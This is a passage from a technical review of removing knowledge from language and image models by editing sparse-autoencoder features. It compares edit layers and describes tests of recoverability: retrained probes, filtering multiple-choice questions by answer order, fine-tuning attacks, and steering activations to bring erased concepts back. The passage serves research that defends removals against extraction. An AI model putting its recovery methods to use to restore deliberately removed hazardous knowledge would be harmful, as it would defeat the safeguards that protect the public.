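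On cybersecurity questions, CRISP reduced Llama's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4% and Gemma's from 33.9% to 27.3%, while RMU reduced them to 33.7% and 28.7%. RMU preserved Llama's MMLU score better in this test, at 61.2% compared with 58.9% for CRISP. On questions about the Harry Potter books, CRISP lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 29.5% in Llama and from 63.1% to 25.7% in Gemma.

These results show that suppression at several layers can work with few side effects, but they don't show that several layers are necessary. Ashuach and colleagues only tried sets of 6 to 13 layers, so they didn't test suppression at a single layer. For Gemma, the best setting in both subjects used layers 4 to 14. The search also included a set reaching layer 20, so extending suppression further into Gemma apparently didn't help.

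The training goal could also allow a leak. It rewards the model when the encoder stops detecting the features, but the activation can still contain the concept when that happens, as with encoder projection. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist in distributed form and that they didn't test whether an attacker could extract it.

### A minor comparison of depths

A small course project offers one of the few direct comparisons of early and late ablation. It ablated a single feature related to Harry Potter at layer 3, 20 or 25 (the last) of Gemma-2-2b. GPT-4 then judged how much the model's text revealed about the books.

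| Layer of the ablation | Familiarity with the books (0–1) | Loss on web text | Loss on Wikipedia | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 | 1.37 |
| 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 | 1.39 |

The familiarity score fell by about 95% at every depth. Removal at the last layer did the least damage on web text, which would favour late removal, but removal at layer 20 did the most damage on Wikipedia.

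This is weak evidence about layers. The unedited model scored only 0.177, so it had little familiarity to lose. The loss on code also rose by about 0.3 in every case, although a Harry Potter feature should rarely fire on code. The project probably inserted SAE reconstructions without adding back the reconstruction error. If so, the SAEs themselves caused much of the damage, and perhaps much of the apparent forgetting. A run with each SAE in place and no feature ablated would have shown how much. The comparison also changes the feature along with the layer, and the early-layer feature's label was about the British royal family.

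### A procedure for choosing layers

No published rule predicts the best layers for a removal, so the choice has to come from tests on the model in question. The evidence above suggests this order:

1. Start with features that affect the unwanted behaviour and match them across layers by decoder similarity. Read texts on which the matches fire before accepting them. Mark layers where the attention or MLP part gives a better match than the previous layer does, because the concept may enter the stream again there.
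2. Edit one layer at a time at several strengths. Record leakage and performance on retained material for each, using questions that the final test doesn't include. A sweep that looks only at forgetting, like the one behind SSPU, can select the layer where an edit does most damage.
3. Switch on the best single-layer edit and look for the concept at every later layer, both in the scores of the matched features and with a retrained probe. The layers where it returns are the first candidates for a second edit.
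4. Repeat the sweep with the first edit active. Two routes can back each other up, so that removing either one changes little and removing both changes a lot. The original ranking of single layers would miss such a pair.
5. Add layers one at a time, as long as leakage falls faster than performance.

Making the last step precise requires a common scale. Let $L_k$ be the score on the forgotten material with $k$ layers edited, $P_k$ the score on the retained material, and $g_L$ and $g_P$ the scores expected from guessing. The next layer is worth adding if

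$$\frac{L_k - L_{k+1}}{L_0 - g_L} > \frac{P_k - P_{k+1}}{P_0 - g_P}$$

Here is an invented example in which guessing gives 25% on both tests:

| Layers edited | Forgotten material | Retained material | Share of leakage removed by the last layer added | Share of performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | | |
| 1 | 60% | 99% | 53% | 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 97% | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 92% | 4% | 7% |

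Under this rule, an operator would add the second layer but not the third. An operator who can tolerate a loss of at most 1 percentage point would stop after the first layer. It also takes many questions to confirm a small gain. With 500 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the third layer's gain of 3 points could be chance.

Neighbouring layers carry overlapping information, so an edit that helped at first may become unnecessary once edits at other layers are added. Switching off each edit in turn at the end shows which ones are still needed.

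## Testing what can still be recovered

Tests for leakage range from a classifier that runs in seconds to repeated fine-tuning of the whole model. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, because an edit that fails them needs revising anyway. How much more testing is needed depends on whether outsiders can read activations, ask the model questions, or train it further.

### Probes at the edited layer and after it

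The test that takes the least compute is running a fixed probe on the edited activations. If the probe still detects the concept, the information is certainly there. This test catches edits that change the wrong directions, such as the encoder projections that left sentiment and toxicity detectable in Llama-2-7B.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the edit may only have pushed the activations across the probe's threshold. The risk is greatest when someone tunes the edit against the same probe. *ESSI* trains its probe on unedited activations, then searches multipliers from 0 down to −50 for the weakest one that stops the probe from detecting the concept. An edit chosen this way passes the test with that fixed probe by design, and a strong negative multiplier may leave the concept easier to detect than before.

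The next step is to train a new probe on the edited activations and score it on texts it has not seen. This test is the most likely to detect leakage from a negative clamp or a mean ablation that applies only where the feature fires.

Any edit disturbs the activations a little, so the result needs a control. Repeat the edit with random features that fire about as often and as strongly, and retrain the probe again. If $A_{\text{edit}}$ and $A_{\text{rand}}$ are the two accuracies and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of the readable signal that the chosen features account for is

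$$\frac{A_{\text{rand}} - A_{\text{edit}}}{A_{\text{rand}} - g}$$

Suppose a retrained gender probe scores 94% after the random edit and 83% after the real one, where chance is 50%. The real edit then removes 11 of the 44 points above chance, so three-quarters of the readable signal remains.

Probes at later layers show whether the concept comes back. If a linear probe fails at the edited layer but succeeds one layer later, the edited activation may still have held the concept in a nonlinear form, or attention may have brought it in from other tokens. Training a small neural network as a probe at the edited layer can help distinguish these cases. If it succeeds, the edited activation still contained the concept. If it also fails, other tokens are the more likely source, and the edit should cover them or move to another layer.

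No published study appears to have retrained a probe for the removed concept after zero-ablating or clamping SAE features in a language model. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and it would be easy to fill because retraining a probe takes little compute.

### When the probe and the answers disagree

Tiwari and colleagues told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false statements wrongly. Their probe, at layer 20, separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They zero-ablated different sets of 16 SAE features and, for each set, recorded how many answers changed and how far the fixed probe's reading moved, relative to its original size.

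| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both of the next two rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Decoder direction most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

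Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading more than three times as far as removing those high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%. Choosing between these two edits by their effect on the probe would therefore favour the one that changes the model's behaviour less.

The disagreement is only partial, though. The features in the top row, which Tiwari and colleagues chose using the probe, moved both the probe and the answers most. Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than intervening on those 16 features did. So a probe can help find the features that matter, provided the ranking also accounts for how strongly they fire.

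A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability either. In a run with 800 statements, ablating the features high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The edit pushed the model towards "False" regardless of the facts, which can't be seen from the number of changed answers alone.

Removing more features also restored some of the original answers. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed but then fell to 10% with 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

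These results come from one model and one layer, and the probe stayed fixed throughout, so they show only how the edits affected what that probe could read from the activations. A new probe might have recovered much of the information that the fixed probe no longer could.

### Questions in all 24 orders

Once a removal passes the probes, or if outside testers can't see the activations, the next test is whether the model can still answer questions on the removed topic. Multiple-choice scores can reflect luck or a preference for one letter, so Farrell and colleagues filter the questions by whether the model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

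The filter is strict and probably discards many questions whose answers gemma-2b-it partly knows. In the standard order, the model answers 560 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions correctly, or 44.0%. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would know about 322, but only 172 questions pass the filter. The filter also practically rules out luck, since 24 independent guesses would all be right about once in 281 trillion attempts.

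For the newer model gemma-2-2b-it, Muhamed and colleagues report that 522 questions (41.0%) pass. Farrell and colleagues give "1522/1273" for the same model, which is a misprint because the number of passing questions cannot exceed the total.

The filter doesn't exclude every shortcut. A model that always picked the longest option would choose the same text however the options were ordered, so it would pass the filter on every question where the longest option is correct. Testing whether the model can find the answer from the options alone would expose this.

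After the edit, the 24 orders reveal how the model gets a question wrong. Each option appears six times in each position, which gives the following patterns:

| What the edited model does | Correct orders out of 24 | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Still knows the answer | 24 | The correct text every time |
| Guesses evenly | About 6 | A mixture of texts and letters |
| Always picks one letter | Exactly 6 | Each text six times |
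| Always picks one wrong option | 0 | The same wrong text every time |

Farrell and colleagues expect a perfectly unlearned model to be right in at most 6 orders of the answer choices. A model could score 6 either by guessing or by always choosing the same letter. They found that gemma-2b-it answered "A" to 62% of questions after RMU, up from 25% before. Part of RMU's low score may therefore come from the model favoring "A", and the model might still state the fact if asked to answer in words.

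A score well below 6 is also a warning, because a model that consistently avoids the correct option is still using some information about which option is correct. If it always picks a wrong option, someone else can rule out that option and guess among the other three, which raises their chance of success from 25% to 33%. Unlearning should therefore aim for a score at chance rather than near zero. Refusals should have their own column, because "I don't know" reveals nothing about the options.

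The fairest score after an edit is the average accuracy over all 24 orders. Requiring a correct answer in every order again would exaggerate how much the edit removed, because a model that got each question wrong in just one order would score 0% despite answering correctly in 23 of the 24.

The same filter can make side effects look smaller than they are. It keeps only the retained questions that the model answers most reliably, which are probably the hardest to disturb. It also leaves few questions to test. Farrell and colleagues had 97 for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. Even if none of the 97 answers changes, the true rate of damage could be as high as 3%. DSG's retained score of 99.34% corresponds to two lost questions out of 305. A second score on unfiltered questions would show whether the model's less reliable answers were damaged more.

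This test is good at detecting knowledge that survives zero ablation, which often leaves answers intact, or a clamp whose gate misses some questions. It can't show whether a clamp removed knowledge or only disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Other uses of the same knowledge

A model can lose the ability to use knowledge in one way but still use it in others. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but it still understood the language and did as well as before on MMLU. Testing only the model's writing would therefore overstate how much knowledge the intervention removed.

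The paper concludes that SAE interventions change a model's typical output without removing its knowledge. That is plausible for this feature, but testing one feature is not enough to support the claim for SAE edits in general. A feature that fires on French text might mainly help the model continue in French, while other features process the meaning. Suppressing those features too could damage comprehension. The finding does show that a feature's label is a poor guide to which abilities suppressing it will remove.

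The equivalent for biology is to test each removed fact in several ways. An evaluator could ask the model to pick the fact from a list of options, state it in its own words, find an error in a passage about it, translate or summarise a text that depends on it, and use it as one step in a longer problem. All the questions should concern the same fact, so that differences in scores reflect how the model has to use the fact rather than which fact is being tested.

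The results can differ, as the earlier tests with news articles and reworded cybersecurity questions showed. This test is therefore a useful check on any edit tuned on multiple-choice questions, most obviously clamps.

### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning tests whether a little training brings the removed knowledge back. This test matters mainly where customers can train a model through an interface without having its weights, because, as Ashuach and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can bypass the edit.

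Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP-Bio test questions for ten epochs (passes through the data). They used DSG, the gated clamp, in two ways. At test time, they applied it to the fine-tuned model. During training, they applied it on every forward pass, so training couldn't improve the answers by adjusting the selected features, which the clamp sets to a constant.

| Protection | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio over ten epochs |
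|---|---|
| RMU alone | Rises quickly and ends above the unprotected model with the same fine-tuning |
| DSG at test time | Rises slowly |
| DSG during training | Drops to chance at once, stays there for about six epochs, then recovers |
| DSG during training and at test time | Stays near chance through epoch 7 |
| RMU, with DSG at test time | Stays near chance throughout |

DSG clearly slowed the return of correct answers, while RMU's weight changes alone offered little protection. Combining the two delayed the return longest. Protection during training moderately lowered MMLU scores in the later epochs, but protection at test time did not.

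Muhamed and colleagues think that using DSG during training forces the model to build new routes to the answers. Alternatively, training with a strong clamp may adapt the later layers to clamped activations, so they work badly when the clamp is off. This would explain why accuracy dropped immediately even without DSG at test time. Testing the trained model on harmless biology could help decide between these explanations.

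It's also unclear why accuracy rose when DSG acted only at test time. The gate may have flagged fewer questions after fine-tuning, or the model may have learned to answer despite the clamp. Activations changed little during fine-tuning, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. Recording the share of flagged questions after each epoch would show which explanation is right.

The strength of the training affects the result as much as the protection does. At a tenth of the learning rate, accuracy hardly changed for any configuration, protected or not. Surviving such weak training doesn't show that a removal is robust, so every experiment needs an unprotected model whose accuracy improves under the same training.

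A more basic limitation is that the experiment trained and tested the model on the same questions. A model with no knowledge of biology could memorise the answers, so a high score after training doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived.

A better test splits the forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help answer questions about the other, then trains the model on the first group and tests it on the second. If the score on the second group rises from 25% to 60%, the training text can't have supplied those answers. Allowing for guesses, the model must still have had about $(60 - 25)/(100 - 25)$, or 47%, of them. This test also works for RMU and for methods such as CRISP that use SAE features to change the weights.

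### Recovery from the edited activations

The most demanding test is to look for a change to the edited activations that restores the removed behaviour, without changing the weights. Cui and colleagues recovered almost all the answers that a clamp had suppressed while the clamp was still on. In the cases where they traced how this happened, the recovery went through the reconstruction error.

A high recovery rate is evidence of poor removal only if it exceeds the rate for a reference model retrained without the forgotten data. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether restoring the related features lets image classifiers recognize erased classes again. Even models retrained from a general pretrained checkpoint without the forgotten data showed high restoration, presumably because they had already learned the features in pretraining. If recovery after a removal method is no higher than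 in these models, it may show only that the features did not come from the forgotten data.

### An audit of image generators

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recovery test that uses SAEs. The team audited Stable Diffusion 1.4 after six methods had erased 13 concepts: objects, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. All six methods change the model's weights, so the results show what an SAE can find after erasure, not how well SAE edits erase concepts.

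The audit requires both the original and the edited model. It first checks that the concept has disappeared from ordinary images. In 21% of the 15,600 candidate cases, both models drew the concept correctly. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough successful erasures to continue.

The researchers trained SAEs on the original model only, then ran the original and edited models on paired prompts, such as one describing a cat and one describing a dog on the same pavement. They looked for features that responded to the erased concept in the original model but less in the edited one. They used the original model's values for 30 of these features to build a fixed direction, which they added to the edited model's activations. As a control, they gave the same values to random features.

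A concept counted as recovered if an image classifier found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. With the better of two rules for choosing where to intervene, the classifier found the concept in 40% of images on average, compared with 2% for random features.

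Recovery depended on the choice of features. In a comparison using the other rule, features that had weakened after the erasure brought the concept back in 22% of images, compared with 4% for features that still responded normally. For styles, a plain difference between average activations worked better than the SAE features (37% against 24%). A failed recovery with an SAE therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone.

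The 40 recoveries call for caution because the researchers had seen results on the test scenes while developing the method. They also ran a test on new scenes with everything fixed in advance, using one combination, cats erased with a method called UCE. The classifier found cats in only 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the main experiment. It found none in the 48 control images, but the difference still fell short of the required 20 points.

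Classifiers also count fragments of a concept, such as cat fur without a cat, as recovery. Adding "a pointillist painting" to one classifier's labels reduced the share of images counted as recovering Georges Seurat's style from 94% to 19%. For the original model's Seurat images, the share fell only from 88% to 75%. Human ratings of a small sample of cat images were more favourable to recovery. Raters judged that 10 of 20 images showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

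The third problem is that the added direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. Adding it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may therefore have kept the ability to draw a cat, or it may only have used the detailed information supplied by the direction. Shi and colleagues claim only that the models still respond to the direction, and leave open how much they retain. Adding the same direction to a model that never learned the concept would help to distinguish between these explanations.

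The audit would also need to change before it could be used on an SAE edit. Adding a zero-ablated feature's contribution back at the same layer reverses the ablation, so it doesn't show whether the model could still recover the removed information. The audit would have to add a direction at a different layer or use one that comes from features outside the edit.

### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error in a test

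The audit keeps the reconstruction error, so its intervention only adds a fixed vector. Shi and colleagues also tried dropping the error for cats erased with UCE, in an earlier version of their method. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation $h$ and $p$ is the added vector, the two versions are

$$h'_{\text{kept}} = h + p, \qquad h'_{\text{dropped}} = \hat h + p = h'_{\text{kept}} - \varepsilon(h)$$

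They compared SAEs of different quality at the most important location, and added a third version that passes on $\hat h$ with no added vector:

| Variance the SAE explains | Cats found: vector added, error kept | Vector added, error dropped | No vector, error dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 77% | 36% | 20% |
| 58% | 84% | 59% | 20% |
| 66% | 88% | 84% | 16% |
| 74% | 82% | 95% | 21% |
| 78% | 89% | 70% | 34% |

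The result hardly depends on the SAE when the error is kept, but when the error is dropped, the same vector looks weak with a poor SAE and very strong with a better one. An auditor who used the poorest SAE and dropped the error would have missed more than half of the recoveries.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that passing activations through the SAE without adding anything brought cats back in 16–34% of images. A likely reason is that the SAE was trained on the original model, so its reconstruction makes the edited activations more like the original ones. This did not happen with Van Gogh's style, so it doesn't affect every concept.

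Dropping the error can therefore hide leakage in a removal test, as in the two-feature example, but in a recovery test it can undo the removal and make the method look worse than it is. The main test should keep the error, as standard SAE edits do. A run that drops the error without any other change will show how much of a result comes from the SAE alone.

It also helps to know how much the error could hold. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) suggests a measure of how far an analysis of features can be trusted:

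$$1 - \frac{\|\hat h - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

For the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used, the value is at most about 0.54. This measures only the length of the error, which can contain all of a concept or none of it whether it is small or large.

A probe trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error tests more directly whether the error contains the concept. If the probe can detect it, zero and mean ablation will leave that information in place no matter how many features are ablated. The operator then needs a better SAE or a projection that also covers the directions the probe found. This test takes no more work than the retrained probe described at the start, so it is worth running before any fine-tuning.

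### Which tests have results

The table lists the published results of each test on SAE edits. A dash means no published result was found for that combination. Mean ablation is omitted because no published results were found for it with any of these tests.

| Test | Zero ablation | Negative clamping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | In a vision model, removing 50 features lowered accuracy only from 19.1% to 16.3% | *ESSI* strengthens the edit until the probe finds the concept in at most 5% of image patches | Accuracy fell by at most 1.9% in two larger language models |
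| Retrained probe, edited layer | — | — | — for SAE directions; LEACE stops linear probes but not small neural networks |
| Retrained probe, later layers | — | — | — |
| Questions that pass the 24-order filter | One question, still answered correctly | 29.64% still correct with a gate, 59.22% without | — |
| Other uses of the knowledge | French comprehension survived the suppression of one feature | Answers about news articles almost disappeared, but over half of the score for reproducing their text remained | — |
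| Further fine-tuning | A profession classifier did not return to using gender | Near chance through epoch 7 with Muhamed and colleagues' double protection | — |
| Recovery from edited activations | A probe could read the concept again | Almost all answers recovered | — |
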